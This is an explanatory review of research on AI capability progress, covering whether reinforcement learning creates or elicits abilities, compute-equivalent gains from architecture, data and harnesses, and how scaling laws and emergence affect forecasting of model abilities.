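Li and Liu's test for whether training created an ability is whether it changed what the model can practically produce. They distinguish abilities that the model already shows reliably, rare ones that appear with more sampling, ones that require a series of unlikely steps, and ones that the model has no practical way to reach. The 29 problems that Du and colleagues studied involve abilities that more sampling reveals. The five-step chain could fall into that category or the next, depending on the number of attempts, so a claim that training created an ability should always state that number.

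According to Li and Liu, reinforcement learning can help create abilities, but usually in combination with something that changes which solutions the model tries. For example, a search program can keep promising partial solutions, and a tool can supply information that isn't in the weights. It is therefore more plausible that reinforcement learning creates abilities in commercial agents, which train with tools, than in small models that answer mathematics problems on their own. Developers would also need to record where the attempted solutions came from and what feedback the model received, not just that they used reinforcement learning.

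### A few hundred different words

Zhang and colleagues asked which decisions the trained model makes differently. They built a hybrid that runs the base model and the trained model side by side. The hybrid samples from the base model unless the two models' most likely next tokens differ, in which case it uses the trained model's token.

The hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model. It solved 18.4% of the AIME problems on the first attempt, compared with 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained model, so it recovered about 90% of the gain from training. Each replacement also affects the text that follows, because the base model continues from it. The hybrid's answers contained about 250 replacements each and were almost twice as long as the base model's.

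All of the hybrid's answers began with "Alright", which alone raised the base model's score to 13.2%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points. Most look unimportant. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary wording, and only about 2% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, so the researchers tried inserting the word by a fixed rule, but the base model's score fell to 4.5%.

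The trained model seems to have learned which word to choose at particular points. The researchers could observe these choices but could not write a rule that reproduced them, which is typical of a learned algorithm. The choices also don't establish whether training creates abilities. With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The hybrid's similar lead over the base model could have been due to chance. Training may therefore teach useful choices but also make the model's answers too similar. If so, the trained model's own pass@256 understates what it learned.

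### Small models and familiar tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, and most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer. The training runs were also short, with 100 updates in the work by Wang, Li and colleagues and 460 for the model that Zhang and colleagues studied. Experiments this short would tend to miss abilities that develop slowly. Du and colleagues cite work by Mingjie Liu and others in which much longer training did extend what a model could solve.

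Public tests are also a problem because the pretraining data may have included competition problems and their solutions. A base model might then solve them from memory after enough attempts, and reinforcement learning would be drawing out memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues removed problems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions from their reinforcement-learning data, but couldn't remove anything from the base model's earlier training. The invented algebra avoids this problem but is further from the work people want models to do.

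### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) examines commercial models and divides the gain differently. A reasoning model may do better than its base model because it gives better answers with the same amount of reasoning, or because it can make good use of more reasoning. Ord finds that training notably improved performance at a fixed reasoning length, but that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. In Ord's example, the chain of thought was about 30 times as long.

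Ord also estimates from OpenAI's charts that letting o1 reason with 100 times as much computation raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times as much computation. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' computation axes, so Ord inferred the increases in computation from the logarithmic scale.

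Peter, a commenter on the essay, objects that public comparisons like these don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because two commercial models may differ in their base model, later training and test settings. A proper comparison would fix the token budget and change one part at a time over several generations of models. Peter adds that developers can train later models on the best results of long reasoning, so an improvement that at first requires more computation for each answer may later become part of the weights.

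Longer reasoning can't explain every gain. In Karan and Du's experiment, reinforcement learning raised the MATH-500 score from 49.6% to 78.5%, while the average response grew only from 600 tokens to 671. The share of a gain that comes from longer reasoning probably depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. That share could reflect either elicitation or creation, since a model might already be able to use a longer chain of thought or might have to learn to. The main consequence for testing is that a strict limit on length could hide much of what a reasoning model can do.

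### What to test, and when

If reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities, a developer could discover many of them before it begins by testing the base model hard. This would mean trying worked examples and different openings, sampling each task many times, and counting even one success. The cost depends on how rare the success is. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a tester needs

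attempts = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

That is 12 attempts for a task the model completes 23.5% of the time, but about 1,230 for the five-step problem, which it solves 0.24% of the time. The tester also needs a reliable way to recognize success. A program can check a number or run some code, but experts would need a long time to find the one sound research plan among a thousand.

If training creates abilities, the developer has to test the trained model, and perhaps versions saved during the run. Under the composition account, a tester could still make a rough forecast by measuring the base model's success rate on each step of a task and calculating the rate for the whole task if training improved each step. For five steps, raising each success rate from 30% to 90% would raise the rate for the whole task from 0.24% to 59%. This works only if the tester knows the steps and the model's errors on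 them are roughly independent.

Testing the base model is worthwhile on either account, because a single genuine success shows that the model can already do the task and that training could make such successes common. Repeated failure is less informative. No public experiment has shown that the long training runs with tools used to produce commercial agents only elicit existing abilities, though such a result would be reassuring.

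## Measuring how much each kind of change contributes

A new architecture, a better prompt and more reinforcement learning can each raise a model's scores, but scores on different tests are hard to compare. Researchers therefore often measure an improvement by estimating how much more compute the older method would have needed to do equally well. The estimate depends on the scale at which they compare the methods, which limits what it can show about how much design and training each contribute.

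### Converting an improvement into compute

Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the compute-equivalent gain in 2023. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, summarized their work in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. In the summary's toy example, an addition to a finished model raises its score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would have, so the gain is 5.

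Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace this single number with a function of compute, f(C). For an old training method A and a new method B,

B with compute C / f(C) performs as well as A with compute C.

If f is 4 at 10^20 operations, the new method needs 2.5 × 10^19 operations to match what the old one does with 10^20. Some changes have the same f at every scale, while scale-dependent improvements have an f that changes with C. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their feed-forward networks for each token. Their f might be 1.1 at 10^20 operations and 4 at 10^25.

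Researchers measure f by ablation. They take a modern training recipe, revert one component to its older version, retrain the model, and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. This differs from disabling an attention head in a finished model, because the retrained model can learn another way to do what the newer component did.

### Small gains from most components

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues, that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho's team had derived it statistically from published models, without retraining any. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, reports that dozens of ways of modelling the data gave a wide range of rates.

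The new experiments used very small models. The researchers trained transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights on a standard collection of web text. They also trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory and were the leading language models before the transformer.

The researchers varied the activation function (the formula that lets a network compute more than weighted sums), how the model marks word order, how it keeps its internal numbers in range, the learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer that turns gradients into updates. Most of these changes gave less than a twofold gain, and the usual learning-rate schedules performed almost equally well.

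The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Two changes that each make training more stable, for example, may help little more together than either does alone. Combining the gains reported in separate papers will therefore tend to overstate progress.

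Some improvements were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other papers: factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts, 1.6 for tokenizers and at most 3 for better data. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is still about 290 times this small-scale total.

### An advantage that grows with scale

Much of the missing factor may come from the move from LSTMs to transformers. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

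The researchers fitted a curve to each kind of model. Both have the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α),

where 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For the transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093. The larger α means that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that f(C) grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

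The same curves give these losses above the floor of 1.9:

| Training compute | LSTM | Transformer | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 operations | 3.36 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| 10^19 (extrapolated) | 2.12 | 1.47 | 0.64 |
| 10^22 (extrapolated) | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The transformer's lead in loss is about the same at the top and bottom of the table. If the transformer had been equivalent to a constant factor more compute, its lead would have shrunk to about 0.22 at 10^22. A lead that doesn't shrink is equivalent to more and more compute, because late in training even a small reduction in loss takes a lot of compute.

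A transformer with all the newer components did not have this kind of growing advantage over an early-style transformer. Their values of α were 0.093 and 0.089. The choice of optimizer also made little difference to α.

### How two changes come to 88%

The second scale-dependent improvement was a change in how developers divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text, which required no new component. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would use about 5.4 times the weights and 1.9 times the text. In 2022, the researchers who built the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. The formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive for this switch gives a gain of about 1.2 times at 10^20 operations and 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure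 for a typical notable model's budget in 2023.

At that budget, they account for a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between weights and text | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| All the scale-invariant changes | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

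The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent improvements together make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, and about 72% of the older estimate of 22,000. The unexplained factor of 6.5 could come from data, tokenizers or many small innovations that nobody tested, or it may partly be an error in the older estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that the older estimate is about ten times too high, because models with newer methods also tended to have more compute.

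The large figures in the table come from extrapolation. Assuming six operations per weight per token, training the biggest transformer in the experiments took around 2 × 10^17 operations, and the 2023 budget is some 65,000 times larger. Extrapolating that far magnifies the effect of small errors in α. When the researchers made the gap between the two values of α 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the losses at 10^16 operations as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent improvements still accounted for most of the total, so the finding that they dominate is better supported than any particular total.

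Tuning is another source of doubt. An influential 2017 paper recommended that LSTMs use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In a test with a small LSTM, the recommended settings gave a loss of 6.5, and turning dropout off lowered it to 5.9. That difference is about as large as the transformer's lead in the earlier table. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both kinds of model, but since 2017 people have put far more effort into finding good settings for transformers, so better settings for large LSTMs may exist.

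The transformer was a designed change with an unusually large effect, but the effect would have looked modest in a trial that used little compute. Its equations were complete in 2017, yet most of the gain in the table depends on how much developers trained it in later years.

### Data and model recipes

Curating data is also a designed change, but Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it. Patel and Han (2026) did, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and an openly published body of text, with recipes ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. They trained models on combinations of these recipes and texts, using up to 10^19 operations per run. Loss on one fixed text isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

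At 10^19 operations, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, since a formula that only added a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores (the match with the earlier 88% is a coincidence).

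This is consistent with the LSTM result, because the comparison starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and so leaves out the largest architectural change. In both experiments, later changes to the transformer were worth only a small factor at small scale. The estimates for data differ more. Gundlach and colleagues allow at most a factor of 3. In the study they rely on, most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, but the same study claimed a tenfold gain for its own newer collection, which is close to Patel and Han's figure.

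Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. They think its main value was making larger runs possible, since long runs on many chips fail in ways that small ones don't. A compute-equivalent gain leaves out this benefit and that of FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention on a chip, which saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

They also expect data quality to matter less for larger models. Bad text takes up capacity that a small model has little of, while a large model may learn more from a larger, messier collection than from seeing a small, clean one dozens of times. They did not test synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely. The factor of 12 is therefore good evidence about small models, but only weak evidence of how much data contributes to gains in commercial ones.

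Better data is also the hardest kind of change to classify as designed or learned. The newest collections in the experiment use a trained classifier to predict which pages will improve performance. People decided to build this filter, but it selects pages using a learned algorithm, and another model is then trained on those pages.

### The same model with different software around it

A 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues was the first broad attempt to measure the gains from changes made after training. It covered prompting, tools, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Each typically improved performance on relevant benchmarks as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in pretraining compute would. Setting up each enhancement cost less than a tenth as much as pretraining, and often less than a thousandth, but some made each answer up to about 100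 times as expensive to produce.

Those numbers are for models from 2023, and later models do some of the same things unprompted. Compute-equivalent gain is also undefined for some tasks. For example, a calculator has no defined compute-equivalent gain on multiplying two 30-digit numbers if no realistic amount of pretraining would let a model do this reliably in one step.

Results from 2026 allow a more direct comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's default harness, costing $26,000, and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, costing $19,000. OpenAI's harness keeps the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work.

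A commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the published scorecard lists an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%, and estimates that it would score about 30% with the harness that Astra used. This completes the comparison, but only roughly.

| | Default harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimated) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

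Changing both the model and the harness, from the top left to the bottom right, raises the score by 92 points. If the harness changes first, it adds about 22 points and the model adds 70. If the model changes first, it adds 55 and the harness adds 37. The true interaction could be larger, because Astra's score can't go above 100%. The harness helps both models, but how much depends on how well their weights can use the reasoning the harness preserves.

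A reader who compared only the headline figures, 7.8% and 99.9%, would credit the new model with all 92 points. One of the four numbers is only an estimate, and the results cover a single benchmark that rewards memory across many steps. Still, they show that OpenAI's harness, which is ordinary software, can raise the score by more than a third of the full scale on the same weights. The harness also changes what outsiders can examine, because its code can be readable while the reasoning it carries between requests is, in Willison's word, "opaque".

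### What the companies' loss figures show

Most of these experiments were tiny by commercial standards. In November 2026, Pachocki published pretraining losses for 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. Kaplan responded in December with a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI figures, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability assigned to the right token rose, in relative terms, by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it. The second line covers less than a year, so a few models determine its slope.

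The change in slope could be partly a measurement artefact. Thezvi notes that OpenAI admits its set of test text is small, and that it may not have corrected for a new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage of code is 90. If the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If the new one cuts it into 95, the loss per token is about 0.95, although the model predicts the passage equally well. With these invented numbers, the new tokenizer would cancel about two years of progress at the earlier rate. An uncorrected tokenizer change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it wouldn't by itself produce a steep fall in loss two years later.

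Toby Ord has also suggested that recent models may simply train on more code, which is what OpenAI uses as its test text. Ivanov tested open models on web pages, code and a mixture of other text, all written after the models' training data ended, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the results. This is some reassurance, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that if the acceleration is real, public information already explains most of it. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, OpenAI could combine the improvements it had accumulated and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw treats this as the default explanation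 but does not claim to know that it is true. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is consistent with it, describing the model as the product of "years of research and big bets" in pretraining and other areas.

A further explanation is that AI systems now help with the research. People have also used this to explain a speed-up at Anthropic, which METR has assessed separately, but nostalgebraist doubts that it applies there (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, late 2026). OpenAI's scores on a general index of capability began rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time of its first reasoning models, when agents were too weak to help much. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speed-up may only reflect its adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI.

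That argument doesn't apply to OpenAI's loss figures, because developers measure the loss before reinforcement learning. Delayed research and extra compute seem the more likely main causes of the 2026 break, since they match its timing and what the company has said. AI assistance could have contributed to either, and the figures don't rule it out.

These explanations also credit different kinds of change. Accumulated research would mean that many designed changes arrived together, while a larger run of an existing recipe would mean more learning under the same design. The chart can't show which is right because, as Raschka notes with regret, it doesn't give the compute behind each model. GPT-4.5, for example, was larger than the OpenAI models released around it, and according to thezvi it had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5.

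### Different abilities at the same loss

Pretraining loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining, as Kaplan showed by comparing GPT-4o with o1. Lorica (2026) discusses o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Its loss was also roughly the same as GPT-4o's, and Lorica attributes much of its higher score to reinforcement learning. The three models span 22 points on Anthropic's index. Frontier scores on Epoch AI's similar index have risen by 16.6 points a year, so if the two scales are comparable, the spread represents more than a year of progress.

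Ivanov's estimate for open models rests on a wider comparison of 19 reasoning models, released over 18 months and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion weights. A formula using only the base model's loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in their capability scores. For a given loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open models overall. The rise at a given loss may include better reward design, longer reinforcement learning and more reasoning per answer.

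These changes tend to arrive together. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that more computation per answer, heavier reinforcement learning and written reasoning all spread within the same few months, around the time scores began to rise faster. A fourth index, built from a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on those conditions. If so, the size of the measured acceleration depends on whether a test resembles what developers have been training for.

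Differences in how much models gain from reasoning with more tokens may also explain why the trend in OpenAI's loss changed in 2026 while the trend in capability indices did not. METR proposed this as a hypothesis in a research note of December 5, according to the Swedish news article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). If the models of 2024 and 2025 were getting better at using extra tokens while their losses hardly moved, their scores would have kept rising, and faster progress in pretraining could later have sustained the rise without a visible change in trend. METR says the note has had less review than its usual reports.

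### Why the shares don't add up

These results don't support a statement such as "60% of progress was designed and 40% learned", because a design affects performance only through training, and training requires some architecture. Before training, a transformer and an LSTM both guess at random, so the transformer's architecture gives it no advantage by itself. Design and training have no separate shares of the progress, just as no particular share of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

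In the fitted curves, one part of the transformer's compute-equivalent gain is fixed by the design, and another part grows with C. The growing part is due to both the design and the training. Some of it may come from learned algorithms that attention makes possible. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, transformers acquired in-context learning when trained on certain data, but recurrent networks trained on the same data did not. But Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so the measured part of their result can't depend on using long contexts.

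Even the rate of progress depends on the baseline, so two different rates can both be correct. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts design every year, with the usual increase in compute but no new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2x.

This is a reason for caution about published rates that appear to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long the compute needed for a given performance takes to halve: 8, 6 and 7½ months. But Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay the same. Over five years, halving every 8 months compounds to a gain of about 180 times, while 1.6 times a year compounds to about 10 times. The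 lower rate covers less because it excludes gains from better data and from changing the size of models.

### Comparisons that still work

We can still ask how much area a rectangle gains when it is widened at a given height. A comparison is meaningful if we specify what stayed the same, what changed, and at what scale.

| Kept the same | Changed | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, test and budget per answer | Prompt or scaffolding | The value of the designed change for those weights |
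| Code, data and prompt | Amount of training | What more learning adds under that design |
| Data and training compute | One component of the recipe | The value of the component at that scale, including what it helps the weights learn |
| Base model's loss | Later training and reasoning length | Progress after pretraining, designed and learned together |

The first comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of design, and outsiders can often make it themselves. The harness results for Astra are nearly a comparison of this kind, but the two runs had different costs. The third comparison is the usual ablation, which becomes expensive at the scales that matter most because each reverted component needs another full training run.

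Davidson describes how a company could get a useful figure with less work. In an invented example, the company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It calculates from how the 2025 recipe improves with compute that this recipe would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. The gain is 10^26 / (3 × 10^25), or about 3.3. Part of that gain exists only because the new recipe had more compute.

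To remove the part of the gain that comes from larger scale, the company would train a smaller version of the 2026 model with the 2025 budget of 10^25 operations. If the old recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match it, the gain at a fixed scale is 2.5. The difference between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from using the new recipe at a larger scale. This difference is small here because compute only tripled. Over the many years between the LSTM and the models of 2023, the same effect accounts for most of the measured gain.

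Davidson asks AI companies to publish such figures. With the training compute for OpenAI's 13 models and the scaling curve of one older recipe, readers could tell whether the steep fall in loss since February 2026 came mainly from new methods or from larger runs.

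## Which gains can be anticipated

The common argument for preferring designed changes starts from the premise that developers can anticipate them, because someone specifies each change before using it. Anticipating a gain can mean forecasting whether a change will help, how much, on which tasks, or when. A developer who adds algebra textbooks to the training data may correctly expect a better model and still be wrong about how much better it will be, whether it will also improve at geometry, and how large it must be before the gain is noticeable. To judge whether the next model will be dangerous, an overseer mostly needs to know which tasks it will be able to do and when.

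### Extrapolating the loss

Developers make their most reliable forecasts about pretraining loss, which depends on what the model learns. If they keep the recipe the same and use more and more compute, the loss falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α).

The curves for LSTMs and transformers had this form, with C as the training compute and E as the floor that no model can get below. Developers estimate E, A and α from small runs. The Chinchilla researchers used a more detailed version, which replaces the last term with two terms, one for the number of weights and one for the amount of text.

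Suppose that three small runs give these (invented) results:

| Training compute | Loss | Drop from the run before |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 operations | 3.50 | |
| 10^20 | 3.10 | 0.40 |
| 10^21 | 2.78 | 0.32 |

The second drop is 0.8 times the first. If the law holds, each further tenfold increase in compute will lower the loss by 0.8 times the previous drop, so the next three drops will be about 0.26, 0.20 and 0.16. The developer therefore forecasts a loss of about 2.16 at 10^24 operations, without having used more than a thousandth of that compute on any run. If the drops continued forever, the loss would approach 1.50, which is E.

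Small errors in the runs cause larger errors in the forecast. If the third run had given 2.79 instead of 2.78, the ratio would have been 0.775 and the forecast 2.22. Developers can reduce this problem by fitting the curve to many runs.

A scaling law also predicts the loss for a given amount of compute, not the date a company will reach it. The date depends on how soon the company can afford the run and how quickly its researchers improve the recipe. According to Cotra and Denain, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as before, so anyone extrapolating the earlier trend would have expected the latest losses years later than they came. If gw is right that two years of delayed research arrived at once, an outsider could have foreseen the acceleration only by knowing about the backlog.

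### From loss to a particular ability

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and very few of them may depend on a given ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication, and that a model learns to multiply, raising the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 90%. This lowers the loss by ln(90)/10,000, or about 0.00045, which is too small to see in the loss curve.

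A high loss doesn't rule out ability either. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the text, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

Loss and ability usually improve together, and the relationship is closest for averages over many tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposes a scaling law that predicts average task performance from loss, and leaves the prediction of individual tasks to later work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined that study's 46 tasks individually in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

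Some of those 28 may be predictable under other conditions. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with those from a second research project. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved regularly in the second project but not in the first, which used fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in the second project, but only because that project's models covered a narrow range of losses. The 39% therefore describes one experimental setup, not the share of all abilities that developers can forecast. It does mean a developer has to check a given task before relying on a forecast for it.

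### Why some abilities appear suddenly

Gains are hardest to forecast on tasks where every existing model does no better than chance, because a forecaster cannot tell from those scores whether or when a later model will do better. Smaller models scored at this level on the tasks used to show emergent abilities in the 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, the Stanford researchers, replied in 2023 that many jumps come from marking that counts only perfect answers. If a model gets each of n tokens right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a perfect answer is p^n. In this invented example, the error per token halves with every tenfold increase in compute:

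| Training compute, relative to the first model | Right, per token | Perfect 5-token answers | Perfect 20-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 15% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| 100 | 92% | 66% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 82% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 67% |

On a test of 500 questions with 20-token answers, the first model would probably get none right, so a developer couldn't extrapolate from that score alone. The model's accuracy per token would already be informative. The developer could extrapolate the trend in that accuracy and raise the result to the 20th power to predict the test score. The Olmo team did something similar when it measured how much probability its small models gave to correct answers.

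This approach doesn't work for every task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured the probability of the correct answer on CommonsenseQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and still found a sudden rise. They also point out that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes. For example, an intruder with 19 of the 20 characters of a password can't log in. A smooth measure may therefore help with forecasting, but it doesn't make the practical change less sudden.

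Chance in training may also explain some of these jumps. The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. When researchers trained several series of models that differed only in their seeds, some series improved smoothly with size and others jumped. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, grammar, and applying a rule to longer inputs than those in training. At some sizes, the models split into one group that had learned the task well and another that had hardly learned it. The share of models in the successful group changed gradually with size.

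Suppose that 5% of small models learn a task, 40% of medium ones and 90% of large ones. A developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see failure, failure and success, and may conclude that the ability requires a large model. But a small model could have learned it with a different random seed. The researchers found the same split between successful and failed runs when they measured performance by loss, so giving partial credit doesn't remove it. A developer who can train only one full-size model can predict only the probability that it will learn this kind of ability, even with perfect knowledge of the training recipe.

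Each of these explanations can be right for some tasks. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly because their parts are useful only together, and their formation causes a bump in the loss curve itself.

### Forecasting an ability before it appears

Snell and colleagues found a way to get information from models that are still at chance. If researchers fine-tune such a model on examples of the task, it may begin to succeed, and the more examples they use, the weaker the model can be. The researchers tested this on saved versions of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. They described the score by a line with a bend in it:

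score = B + A × max(T − loss, 0).

B is the score at chance, A is how steeply the score rises after the bend, and T is the pretraining loss at which the model begins to improve. A second formula describes how T depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

T = k × (log D)^a + c.

The researchers couldn't observe T directly, so they fitted both formulas together to the models' scores. Extending the second formula down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for models without fine-tuning. Suppose the bend comes at a loss of 2.20 with 4,096 examples, 2.15 with 1,024 and 2.10 with 256. If each further fourfold cut in examples lowers the loss at the bend by another 0.05, models that see only four examples in their prompt will begin to succeed at a loss of 1.95. The developer can then use a scaling law to work out how much compute that loss requires.

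On four tests, including MMLU and GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the forecasts came within 0.1 of the loss at which the ability appeared. In some cases, they used only models trained with a quarter of the compute the ability required. This is good evidence that there can be signs of an ability before any ordinary test detects it.

The forecasts are less precise when converted to dates, because the rate of progress can change. At OpenAI's rate before February 2026, reducing the loss by 0.1 would have taken about four and a half years, and at the later rate it takes less than eight months. (The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measured its loss on different text.) The method also needs a chosen task and, often, several hundred worked examples of it. Snell and colleagues tested it on abilities that larger open models already had, so they knew these abilities could emerge. An overseer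 worried about an ability no model has yet shown wouldn't know this.

### Forecasting test scores

If models already do better than chance, developers can try to forecast the score itself. One common way is to predict the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, but the errors of the two steps compound. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model*, skip the loss and fit the score directly:

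−ln(score) = A / C^α.

Multiple-choice scores are first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. With four choices, 40% right becomes (40 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 20%. If α is 0.2 (an invented value), a model with a rescaled score of 20% would reach 36% with ten times the compute and 53% with a hundred times.

The researchers trained models with up to 17 billion weights and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict scores from runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a test of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming test, the error of 1.5 points was about 13% of the score, because the models solved few of the problems.

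These results and the finding that most tasks scale unpredictably come from very different conditions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Krajewski and colleagues kept one recipe, one mixture of data and, for this test, one ratio of text to weights, as a developer might within a single project. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can't be used to predict when a model will start to succeed at something new. Their largest runs used about 4 × 10^22 operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of the number used to train Olmo 3.

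The best-known forecast over a larger gap is OpenAI's for GPT-4. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with a thousandth of the compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could fall as models grew, though the overall trend was smooth. The forecast therefore estimated GPT-4's general performance on short programming problems but did not predict which ones it would solve.

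None of these formulas covers what happens after pretraining, which has produced much of the recent improvement. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to include it by using the scores of thousands of finished models from many developers. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of the models exceed, and treated it as what a developer could attain with the post-training methods of the time. At 10^24 operations, this score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

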